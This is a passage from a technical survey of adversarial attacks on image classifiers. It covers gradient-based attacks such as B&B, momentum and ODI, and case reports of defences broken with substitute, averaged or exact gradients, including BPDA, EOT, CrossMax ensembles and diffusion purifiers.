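B&B, which Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) describe in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, avoids the same problem by searching along the border where the model's prediction changes. It starts from an image that the model assigns to a different class from the clean image, normally the closest such image in the dataset. It finds the border on the line between the two images, then follows it towards the clean image. The label-only Boundary Attack moves in a similar way, but B&B uses gradients to choose its direction.

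Let x be the clean image and x̃ the current point. Each step δ solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise the distance from x̃ + δ to x, subject to b · δ = c and |δ|² ≤ r

Here b is the gradient at x̃ of the gap between the correct class and its closest rival, and c is the value that puts the new point on the border if the border is locally flat. The limit r keeps the step within the region where that approximation is reasonable. The step must also keep every pixel value valid.

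At the border, the two leading classes have equal probabilities. Neither probability can round to 1, so the softmax cannot saturate in the way that blocks PGD at the clean image. Brendel and colleagues argue more generally that a model's gradients are most likely to be reliable at the border. The attack can still fail if the border is jagged, or if it leads to a point that is not the closest adversarial example.

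Each attack was tuned separately on six models, with budgets set so that the best attack left roughly half the images correctly classified. Accuracy was between 0.1 and 14.0 percentage points lower under B&B than under PGD. The difference was smallest on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network (57.0% against 57.1%). It was 10.8 points on a model defended by logit pairing, which masks gradients, but it was largest on an undefended ResNet-50, at a budget of only 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nothing in an undefended network is designed to mask gradients, so part of B&B's advantage probably comes from more precise steps at very small budgets, and a gain over PGD is not necessarily a sign of masking.

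Schwinn and colleagues found B&B less dominant. It beat PGD in six of their nine rows and did slightly worse in the other three. DSNGD matched or beat B&B in all nine, usually by one to three points.

### Momentum and better starting points

DSNGD combines noise with memory, and attackers had used memory alone before. An attack with momentum keeps a running sum of its past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / |∇ₓL|₁

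The last term divides the new gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so that every step contributes equally. With μ = 1, earlier gradients keep their full weight. DSNGD on CIFAR-10 is similar because its weights barely fall with distance, but it adds noise before computing each gradient and does not scale the gradients to equal length.

The results for N-PGD suggest that using past gradients without added noise helps little in white-box attacks. Schwinn and colleagues tried momentum values from 0.5 to 1.0, but N-PGD beat PGD in only three of the nine rows, by at most 0.8 points, and DSNGD beat N-PGD in all nine. The noise therefore seems to matter. Running DSNGD with σ fixed at zero would separate the effect of noise from that of past gradients more cleanly, because Nesterov momentum also differs from DSNGD in where it computes each gradient. Adding momentum to DSNGD did not help either.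 On the fast-trained CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under attack was 39.0% with momentum and 37.0% without it.

Croce and Hein found momentum somewhat more helpful. They compared six versions of PGD on 43 models, and the one that most often performed best used momentum and a step size of ε/4. Changing the loss made a bigger difference. With that version, switching from the usual loss to one that compares logits lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 50.42%. This gain of 4.4 points is larger than DSNGD's in seven of its nine rows, and it takes no extra computation. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ and the average includes several defences with badly masked gradients.

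Momentum and averaging both improve transfer, and combining them improves it more. Wu and colleagues attacked VGG-13 with images computed on DenseNet-121. Momentum alone succeeded on 68.7% of images, averaging alone on 80.3% and the combination on 86.7%. The order was the same in all six pairs of networks they tried. All three attacks took five steps, but the two with averaging used 20 gradients per step, so they used 100 gradients per image while momentum alone used 5. Momentum alone might have come closer to their success rates with 100 gradients.

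Another improvement that takes little compute is to change where the attack begins. A network often gives nearly the same output at all of PGD's random starting points, so many restarts explore the same region. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) introduces output-diversified initialization (ODI), which picks starting points with more varied outputs. The attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, takes two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, and starts the attack from there. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the outputs at different starting points was 6.41 with ODI and 0.38 with random noise.

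With 20 restarts and the same total number of steps, ODI lowered accuracy under PGD from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.5% to 42.3% on ImageNet. On MNIST the change was 0.1 percentage points. A tuned version reached 44.00% on CIFAR-10 with 3,000 steps per image, while MultiTargeted, which pushes each image towards every wrong class, needed 180,000 steps to reach 44.03%.

Tashiro and colleagues thus achieved gains on CIFAR-10 about as large as those of DSNGD on well-trained networks, without changing the gradient. The gains from the two methods also partly add up. In the earlier version of the DSNGD paper, ODI lowered the TRADES CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD from 59.3% to 57.5%, below the 58.0% that DSNGD later reached without ODI. Adding four-sample averaging to ODI lowered accuracy further, to 56.8%. On the other seven kinds of model in that version, ODI changed the PGD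 result by at most 0.3 points.

### Missing comparisons

Schwinn and colleagues did not compare DSNGD with AutoAttack, which would have been the most informative comparison. However, they tested some of the same released networks as Croce and Hein, who did use AutoAttack. On the TRADES CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 58.0% under DSNGD and 53.08% under AutoAttack, which had a slightly smaller budget of 0.031. Croce and Hein used the full test set of 10,000 images. A sample of 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 3 points here, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the DSNGD result apparently overstated this network's robustness by several points.

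On the TRADES network for MNIST, DSNGD did better than AutoAttack, reducing accuracy to 89.9% compared with 92.8%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. But plain PGD had already reached 91.2% in the DSNGD experiments, so more than half of the advantage came from how PGD was run or from the choice of images. Those experiments used 2,000 evaluations per image and a tuned number of restarts. The results on the two networks suggest that DSNGD could find some adversarial images that AutoAttack misses, but would be a poor substitute for it.

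These experiments also omit ImageNet, which the earlier version names as a task for later work. The number of gradients an attacker must average there depends on how strongly they vary around each image, and nobody can infer that from results on small images. The transfer experiments on ImageNet do not fill this gap because they used undefended networks.

No other group appears to have repeated the DSNGD experiments. The follow-up by Schwinn, Raab and colleagues adds noise to the model's output instead of the image. Their loss, Jitter, divides the logits by the largest of them, multiplies by a constant and applies the softmax. It then adds Gaussian noise and measures the distance to the correct answer. The noise is meant to make the attack try different wrong classes, because ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 mostly produce the same few confusions, such as cat with dog.

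Jitter left the lowest accuracy on all 19 robust CIFAR-10 models. Its lead over the next best loss was about one point or less on 16 of them, and was largest, at 13.8 points, on a model whose logits are all close to zero. That model's accuracy was 52.34% under the usual loss, 18.29% with the logits rescaled, and 7.54% under the complete loss with noise. Most of that model's apparent robustness therefore again came from the scale of its logits. An evaluator should probably correct for that scale first, then check whether averaging still adds anything.

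### Later attacks that sample the neighbourhood

Researchers have averaged gradients over nearby points for longer in transfer attacks, varying where they sample and how they use the samples. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) compares attacking a source model to training a network on a small dataset. An attack can overfit its source model just as a network can overfit its training images. The paper uses the variation among gradients around the image to stabilize the attack's direction.

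*Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) takes its samples in a chain. Each noisy copy becomes the starting point for the next, and the attack averages the gradients at all of them:

g = (1/(N + 1)) · Σ ∇ₓL(xⁱ), where xⁱ⁺¹ = xⁱ + ξᵢ

Every pixel value in ξᵢ is uniform between −βε and βε, where β is not the same constant as in DSNGD. The moves accumulate, so the samples drift away from the image, and after 12 moves a pixel value has typically changed by 2βε. The average therefore mixes several smoothing widths, which may make the attack less sensitive to the choice of width.

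Two papers disagree about where the useful gradients are. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) reports that gradients near the clean image transfer especially well, and collects them through momentum in the early steps. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) instead samples around the adversarial image. It looks for regions where the loss is high on average and varies little, on the theory that an image on a broad plateau will transfer to another model better than one on a narrow peak. The paper also notes that simple random sampling loses its effect as the attack proceeds, because most of the sampled points end up with similar losses.

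These experiments measure transfer, or how often adversarial examples made on a source network fool a second, target network. An attack can transfer better than PGD without finding any adversarial examples on the source that PGD would have missed. Transfer rates also depend heavily on the pair of networks. In tests by Wu and colleagues, ordinary multi-step attacks from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, while those from VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on only 15.9%. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a poorly matched source rather than a property of the target's gradients.

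The results in individual papers call for some caution, even as evidence about transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) sorts transfer attacks into six classes and tests the attacks in each class under the same settings. Some failed to beat established baselines.

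## Case reports: defences broken with substitute or averaged gradients

A case report describes an attack on one defence. A successful attack refutes the defence's claim for that model and budget, and anyone can check the result by running the classifier on the altered images and measuring how much each pixel value has changed. The check doesn't depend on how the attacker found the images, so even a crude or biased gradient estimate can be enough to refute the claim. A failed attack doesn't show that the defence works, because a better attack may exist.

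Case reports are a poor guide to how common gradient masking is, since attackers tend to pick defences they expect to break. Athalye and colleagues reduced this problem by attacking the defences in all nine papers accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The table gives accuracies in percent. The "before" column holds the designers' claim or the result of their strongest attack.

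| Defence | Data | Type of masking | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | BPDA | 50 | 0 |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, stochastic | BPDA and EOT | over 60 | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | High-confidence examples | no claim | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | EOT | one-step test only | 0 |
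| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | EOT | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | BPDA | 46 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | BPDA | 96 | 55 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | None found | Many-step gradient attacks | 46 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | Many-step gradient attacks | 16 | 15 |

The budget was 0.031, or about 8/255, in most rows and 0.015 for cascade adversarial training. The input transformations and Defense-GAN had limits on Euclidean distance instead.

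Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. PixelDefend's remaining 9% accuracy is no better than guessing among ten classes. The other two defences, which were not broken, both train on adversarial images. One of them, cascade adversarial training, had claimed very little robustness. It kept about 15% accuracy at a perturbation size where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%.

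### Substituting for a layer

Many defences process the image with some function g and pass the result to an ordinary classifier f, so the complete model computes f(g(x)). If g rounds, compresses or runs a long search, backpropagation through it returns nothing useful. But a preprocessor that preserves the content of an image usually changes it only slightly. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat the derivative of g as that of the identity function, which is 1. In its simplest form, BPDA therefore works as follows:

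1. Run the real g on the current image.
2. Run f on the result and backpropagate through f, stopping at g's output.
3. Use that gradient as if it were the gradient at x, and take an ordinary PGD step.

More generally, the attacker can replace any troublesome layer with a differentiable function that resembles it, but only in the backward pass.

Replacing the layer in both passes works worse than replacing it only in the backward pass. For example, if the defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, an attacker who uses the identity in both passes is attacking the undefended classifier. The attacker might move a thousand pixel values from 0.52 to 0.54, find that the undefended classifier is now wrong, and stop. The defence then rounds them all back to 0.5. With the real rounding in the forward pass, the attacker sees that the prediction has not changed and keeps changing the pixels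 until some values cross 0.55. Athalye and colleagues found that substitution in both passes failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than PGD would. The error depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real layer. Averaging more gradients at the same point does not reduce this error, though it does reduce sampling noise.

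Thermometer encoding shows a substitute other than the identity. The defence turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, because it exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. The substitute gives level k the value x − k/10, limited to the range from 0 to 1, which has a usable slope. (The paper says that rounding this value down recovers the encoding, but it should be rounding up. At level 3 the substitute gives 0.36, and the encoding has a one there.)

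The designers' own attack for these discrete inputs reduced accuracy to 50%, while BPDA reduced it to 1% with perturbations half as large. A version with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under the designers' attack but only 30% under BPDA, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. This version had trained against the weaker attack and apparently learned to resist little else. The original results already showed a warning sign, because a transfer attack using images computed on a different adversarially trained model lowered this version's accuracy to 67%, further than the designers' white-box attack did.

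PixelDefend can change each pixel value by only a limited amount, so the identity is a reasonable substitute for its purifier. BPDA reduced accuracy to 9%, close to the figure of about 10% that Uesato and colleagues got with SPSA, which needs no substitute. Athalye and colleagues also tried PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found that it added no robustness.

Athalye and colleagues broke one of the seven defences, local intrinsic dimensionality, without correcting its gradient. This statistic is based on the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours inside the network. Its designers proposed it for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence, but they reported that an attack aimed at it had failed. The statistic is differentiable, but its gradient treats the current neighbours as fixed, even though they change as the attack alters the image. Athalye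 and colleagues ignored the detector based on this statistic and searched for images that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of clean images.

### Averaging over the defence's randomness

Against a defence that applies a random transformation t to each image, an attacker who uses EOT tries to raise the average loss over all the transformations that the defence might draw:

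F(x) = E_t[ L(θ, t(x), y) ]

∇F(x) = E_t[ ∇ₓL(θ, t(x), y) ]

EOT estimates the second average from a fresh sample of transformations at every step, and the sample can be small. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step gave useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random with probabilities that depend on how active they are. They also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode. The defence's designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. The new attack reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

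*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, which proposed random resizing and padding, called an attack over many more of the defence's random patterns "computationally impossible". The defence has 32 possible image sizes and, counting the positions for each, about 12,500 patterns. An attacker can use a random sample of these instead of all of them, because the sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average gradient over all patterns.

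A randomised classifier may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so it is less clear what counts as a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore also applied a strict rule, under which an attack succeeded only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. An image that the classifier gets wrong 90% of the time meets this rule only 35% of the time. Random resizing still had 0% accuracy under the strict rule, and activation pruning had less than 10%.

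One input transformation drops random pixels and fills them in, and another rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. Both are random and have no useful derivative, so the attack averaged BPDA gradients over many random draws. It made the classifier give the attacker's chosen wrong label on every image.

EOT resembles the averaging in DSNGD but estimates a different gradient. EOT estimates the gradient of F, the defence's average loss, and becomes more accurate with more samples. If an attacker adds noise, more samples instead bring the estimate closer to the gradient of a smoothed version of F, whose peaks may be in different places. EOT doesn't help against a defence without randomness, because every draw gives the same gradient, but added noise may still carry the attack past a bump in the loss.

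When a defence adds Gaussian noise to the image, the expected loss is already a smoothed loss, with a width chosen by the defender. An attacker who averages gradients may therefore find the loss fairly smooth, even if it looks very jagged when gradients are computed one at a time.

### Defense-GAN and the remaining 55%

Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network trained to produce images of digits from a short list of numbers z. To classify an image x, the defence uses many steps of gradient descent to search for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. Backpropagating through all those steps gives useless gradients.

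Reparameterisation avoids the search. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and the defence's preprocessing leaves its outputs alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). For Defense-GAN the generator itself can serve as h, because a perfect search would return any image that the generator can produce unchanged. The attacker then solves

minimise over z: |G(z) − x|² + c · ℓ(G(z))

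where ℓ is small when the classifier is wrong and the constant c sets how much that matters relative to staying close to x. Gradients pass through the generator only once. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples of this kind for every image. On average they lay about 1.4 times as far from the original as those for an undefended classifier.

These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search does not return exactly the image that the attacker supplied, and the small difference undid the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55%. They reported both results, with the caveat that the defence would have 0% accuracy if its search were perfect.

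The 55% stood as an open challenge until Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) took it up in the 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They also searched over z, but required the classifier to be wrong on noisy versions of the generated image as well:

maximise over z: E_τ[ ℒ( G(z) + σ τ/|τ| ) ], subject to |G(z) − x|/784 ≤ 0.0051

Here ℒ is large when the classifier is wrong, τ is Gaussian noise, and σ is the length to which the attack scales the noise. With 100 noise samples per step and σ = 0.5, the attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% under the same budget and settings. The designers' original settings used a shorter search of 200 steps, which gives results that vary more from run to run. Against those settings, the attack tried values of σ from 1 to 3.5 and reduced accuracy to 5%.

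Jalal and colleagues call this EOT, but the attacker adds the noise to stand in for the unknown error of the defence's search. The method therefore lies somewhere between averaging over the defence's real randomness and smoothing. Real EOT would have been far slower. With the settings of Athalye and colleagues, one classification takes 20 searches of 20,000 steps each, so 100 draws would take 40 million search steps for each step of the attack.

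This perturbation budget is large. A distance of 0.0051 per pixel on a 784-pixel image is a Euclidean distance of 4.0, whereas Athalye and colleagues needed 1.45 on average to fool an undefended classifier. Defense-GAN may therefore offer some protection against smaller changes, but the claim at this budget was wrong, and the 55% figure reflected the limits of BPDA.

### A front end that learned to mask

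The ICLR defences blocked gradients with rounding, randomness or long loops, which an evaluator can find by reading the code. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a defence with none of these. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser on PGD examples for at most one pass through the data at a tiny learning rate. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which carries the input directly to the output and normally helps gradients flow.

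The combined models kept the accuracy of the original classifier and lost only a few points of accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts. A variant of BPDA then broke them with a success rate of nearly 100%. Athalye and colleagues had noted that BPDA can give a more useful gradient even when the network is already differentiable, as it did here. The result also limits what one can conclude from the good record of PGD training, since this network was trained on PGD examples and still learned to mask its gradients. This may be because the frozen classifier left the denoiser little else to learn in so short a time.

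Function-value attacks were partly effective against the single models. Boytsov and colleagues defeated these attacks too by combining three models and picking one at random for each prediction or gradient. A two-sided difference then often compares the outputs of two different models. If their losses differ by 0.5 and σ = 0.01, the estimated slope is off by 25.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of this kind built on adversarially trained classifiers had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack designed for the ensemble. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints an easily missed warning that recommends its version for randomised models. That version contains only gradient attacks, so it omits Square Attack, the one component that might have exposed the masking.

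### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that copies each image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4. It shifts each copy by up to three pixels, adds noise, and slightly alters the contrast and colour, all at random, then stacks the copies into a single input. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the budget of 8/255. Simple classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers each make a prediction, and an unusual voting rule called CrossMax combines them.

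Their best model without adversarial training kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the randomised version of AutoAttack. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above the best published result at the time. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from 128 images, so its margin of error is about 8 points.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also believed in the defence because an attack on a network's final layer left most of its intermediate layers predicting the right class, so a vote among layers should be hard to change. However, that attack targeted only the final layer. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked any one layer directly, its accuracy fell to zero.

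Fort and Lakshminarayanan's other reason was that attacks on the model produced pictures that people could understand. Given a pear and the target class "apple", the attack drew an edge that divided the pear into two apples. They hypothesised that a model whose attacks look meaningful will also be robust. But the attack on the pear had a budget of up to 128/255, sixteen times the usual one. In the same paper, they also got recognisable pictures by attacking ordinary, fragile models using random shifts, noise and a sum of perturbations at many resolutions. The defence builds the same techniques into the model, so meaningful-looking gradients may come from the averaging and not from robustness.

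CrossMax takes the scores that each predictor gives to each class and processes them in three steps:

1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score, so that its favourite class gets 0 and the others are negative.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor gave that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the predictors (or, when the predictors are layers of one network, the k-th highest score).

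If aᵢ is what predictor i gives a class after the first step, the final score for that class is

Y = median(aᵢ) − max(aᵢ)

This formula explains much of the masking. No final score can exceed 0. If more than half of the predictors give the correct class their highest score, the median and maximum of that class's scores across predictors are both 0, and they stay at 0 when the image changes slightly. The gradient of the correct class's final score is therefore zero, so an attacker can make progress only through the other classes' scores.

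Their gradients are misleading too. Suppose three predictors all classify an image as a dog, and after the first step they give "cat" scores of −1, −4 and −6. The final score for "cat" is the median minus the maximum, −4 − (−1) = −3. If the attacker brings the first predictor closer to an error, from −1 to −0.5, the final score drops to −3.5. An attacker who follows the gradient would therefore undo the progress on the predictor that is easiest to fool. A plain average would have risen from −3.67 to −3.5. The gradient also changes abruptly whenever a different predictor becomes the median or the maximum.

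Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted the deciding predictor to keep changing during an attack, and saw this as a source of robustness. It does make the vote hard to change by attacking one predictor. But if an attacker makes every predictor favour "cat", then "cat" scores 0 and "dog" normally scores less, so CrossMax normally picks "cat" over "dog". A plain average of the predictors is therefore a natural substitute for CrossMax when computing gradients, similar to the substitutions used in BPDA.

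To check for masking, they replaced the last step of CrossMax with a mean on a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.8% to 39.1%, and they argued that masking would have caused a much larger fall. The check seems weak, because the second subtraction and all the randomness were still in place, and the adversarial training had probably given the model some real robustness.

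Zhang and colleagues examined the defence in a report first published in November 2024 and revised in February 2025. They found a spiky loss surface, on which a single gradient poorly predicts the loss a short distance away. They also ran a unit test of whether the attack could find adversarial examples known to exist. The attack passed only 60% of the time, which is too unreliable to support a claim of robustness. They traced the gradient masking to both the randomness and CrossMax.

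They then adapted the attack to the defence in stages. Averaging over the defence's randomness with EOT kept improving the attack up to about 100 samples per step, ten times as many as activation pruning had needed. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 61.8% under AutoAttack to about 11% under the complete attack, which is close to chance. The 61.8% figure is lower than the published 72% because they attacked a smaller demonstration version that Fort had released.

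### An error in the attack, and the reply

The first version of the report gave a lower robust accuracy for the defence, close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this incorrect result to a mistake in how the attack restarted.

The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Each round kept every pixel value within 8/255 of its starting image, but rounds after the first mistakenly started from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The allowed change therefore grew by 8/255 per round, reaching 160/255 after 20 rounds. Fort measured changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. One of the published attack's images had changed by 83/255, which is easily visible.

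Fort found the error in December 2024 while trying to reproduce the attack. Zhang agreed the same day, and Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. A single line of code comparing each finished image with the original would have caught it. The correction changed the CIFAR-10 result from nearly 0% to about 11%. The conclusion still held, but confirming that required rerunning the attack.

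Fort argued in January 2025, before the revised report appeared, that the defence keeps meaningful robustness when attacks stay within the budget. A stronger model, which used predictions from all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under Fort's own attack, a figure Fort describes as preliminary. This is well above the 1% that guessing would give, but it is an upper bound from one attack and less than half of the 48% originally claimed for the best ensemble.

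Fort also questioned whether all the successful attacks should count. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two attacked images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Most people chose the same classes as the model when given a short list of options. If a change of 8/255 really turns a picture of a house into a picture of a road, then the model's answer is arguably correct and the image is not an adversarial example.

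This is a fair objection to the usual way of scoring, which assumes that no change within the budget alters what an image shows, but the evidence for it is thin. Two images and a short list of options are not enough to establish how often such alterations happen, and CIFAR images are so small and blurred that people may hesitate over the originals too. For the CIFAR-10 claim to hold, people would have to agree with the model on most of the images that make up the gap between 61.8% and 11%, which is about half of the test set. Showing people the clean and attacked versions of a random sample, without telling them which is which, could test this.

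## Case reports: image purifiers based on diffusion models

Most of the defences described so far have gradients that are zero, misleading or very noisy, so attackers replaced the gradient with something else. By contrast, the exact gradient of a diffusion purifier usually exists and leads to adversarial examples, but computing it in the ordinary way takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Early evaluators therefore approximated it, and their poor approximations made the purifiers look much stronger than they were.

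### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a defence called DiffPure. The defence first mixes the incoming image x, which may be an attacked one, with Gaussian noise u:

x₀ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · u

The diffusion model then removes the noise over about 100 steps on CIFAR-10, adding a little fresh noise at each one, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The defense doesn't require retraining the classifier or predicting which attack it will face.

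With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90 on CIFAR-10, and the noise has a standard deviation more than five times the attacker's budget of 8/255. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, but too much noise erases what the image shows, so the noise level is a compromise. They also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean one. That bound is never smaller than the attacker's perturbation, so it does not show that purification brings an attacked image closer to the original.

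With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 5.4 points above the best adversarially trained network of that size that used no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, they reported 40.93% to 44.39% for three classifiers. They attacked 512 images on CIFAR-10 and used EOT with 20 purifications.

### Four ways to get the gradient

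Let xₖ be the image after k denoising steps and zₖ the fresh noise, so that xₖ₊₁ = Fₖ(xₖ, zₖ). Backpropagation starts from the classifier's gradient at the purified image and works back through the steps:

gₖ = Jₖᵀ gₖ₊₁

Here Jₖ is the matrix of derivatives of Fₖ at xₖ. To apply it, ordinary backpropagation stores all the network's intermediate values for every step. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes of memory, so 100 steps would take about 200 gigabytes. The attacker also has to repeat the computation for each EOT sample.

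The simplest workaround is BPDA with the identity as substitute, which replaces every Jₖ with 1. This worked on PixelDefend, which may change each pixel value only slightly. A diffusion purifier has no such limit, and it removes some patterns much more thoroughly than others. Suppose it keeps 90% of a coarse pattern and 1% of a fine one, and the classifier is five times as sensitive to the fine pattern. With the identity substitute, the attacker's step consists mostly of the fine pattern, which the purifier almost entirely removes. This step raises the loss only a quarter as much as an equally long step along the true gradient.

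Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation. The attacker solves a second equation backwards in time to compute the gradient, reconstructing the intermediate images along the way so that they don't have to be stored. But the defence takes finite steps, and a solver running backwards does not retrace them exactly. If each forward step shrinks a value by 10% and each backward step raises it by 10%, every pair of steps loses 1%, and 100 steps forward and 100 back leave only 37% of the original value. The network's derivatives depend on the image at which the attacker evaluates them, so wrong intermediate images give a wrong gradient.

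Lee and Kim instead shortened the chain of denoising steps. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in five large steps as in 100 small ones, though less accurately, and five steps fit in memory. This surrogate chain gives the exact gradient of a slightly different defence, so the error in the gradient depends on how closely the two defences match.

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the real defence. The attacker runs the purifier forward and saves only the image and the noise at each step, which takes about 2.5 megabytes for 100 steps on a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker then works backwards one step at a time, rerunning each step from its saved image, backpropagating through it and freeing the memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that the gradient matched ordinary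 backpropagation to within about one part in a million. Rerunning the steps roughly doubled the computing time. The remaining error is sampling error from the random draws.

### Lee and Kim's re-evaluation

Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 steps on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with 20 purifications (EOT samples) per gradient, and repeated each experiment five times. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used gradients from the surrogate chain. The rest of the attack was the same, including the number of EOT samples, so the 27.5-point difference came from the gradient method.

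They found an even larger gap for GDMP, a purifier that pulls the image back towards the original input during denoising. Its designers had evaluated it with BPDA. The table gives accuracies in percent for three versions.

| Version of GDMP | No attack | BPDA | PGD with surrogate chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull towards the input | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| Pull by squared difference | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
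| Pull by structural similarity | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

Under BPDA, the three versions look equally robust. The better attack shows that the pull meant to preserve the image's content badly weakens the defence, presumably because it also preserves the perturbation. A poor gradient estimate can therefore mislead designers about which parts of a defence help.

Nie and colleagues reported that a purifier combined with an adversarially trained classifier was more robust than either part alone. In Lee and Kim's tests, however, one such classifier had 69.03% robust accuracy alone and 58.24% behind the purifier.

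Lee and Kim also found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD with EOT on DiffPure, which kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. They recommended PGD with EOT, using exact gradients where memory allows and the surrogate chain otherwise.

### DiffAttack and the exact gradient

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) recomputed the chain one segment at a time, a form of checkpointing. They worried that gradients would vanish over thousands of layers, so they added a second loss at intermediate steps to push the partly denoised image away from the image that had the same amount of noise while noise was being added. Reported accuracy for DiffPure fell from 70.64% to 46.88%. For a purifier based on a DDPM, a diffusion model that works in discrete steps, it fell from 75.00% under BPDA to 54.69% under DiffAttack.

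The DiffAttack result is weaker independent confirmation of Lee and Kim than it appears. The attack changed the loss and the gradient together. According to Du and colleagues, the released code still used the adjoint method for DiffPure, and the published figures came from results recorded while the attack was running. When they purified each of the attack's images 50 times afresh, accuracy was 61.57% for DiffPure and 67.65% for the DDPM purifier.

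Du and colleagues then compared all four kinds of gradient on DiffPure at 8/255. They used 20 EOT samples throughout and judged each finished image by the average output over 50 new purifications.

| Gradient | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Identity substitute | 93.7 | 86.1 |
| Adjoint | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| Surrogate chain | 87.1 | 50.6 |
| Exact, by checkpointing | 93.3 | 41.8 |

The adjoint attack had almost no effect here, which is hard to reconcile with the 70% to 74% that the two earlier groups measured. Differences in how each group counted successes may explain part of the gap. The sample was also small. The paper reports 100 images, but a score of 91.67% is impossible with 100 images and matches 55 out of 60. The other rows use 510 images, so the gap of nearly 9 points between the surrogate chain and the exact gradient is probably real. On ImageNet, in a test of only 100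 images, exact gradients lowered the accuracy of two classifiers to 22% and 34%, from the 40.93% and 44.39% first reported.

The exact attack took 18 minutes per image, the adjoint attack 23 and the surrogate attack 4. The adjoint method saved memory but not time. A surrogate chain still makes sense for a first test, since it finds most of the weakness with a fraction of the computation.

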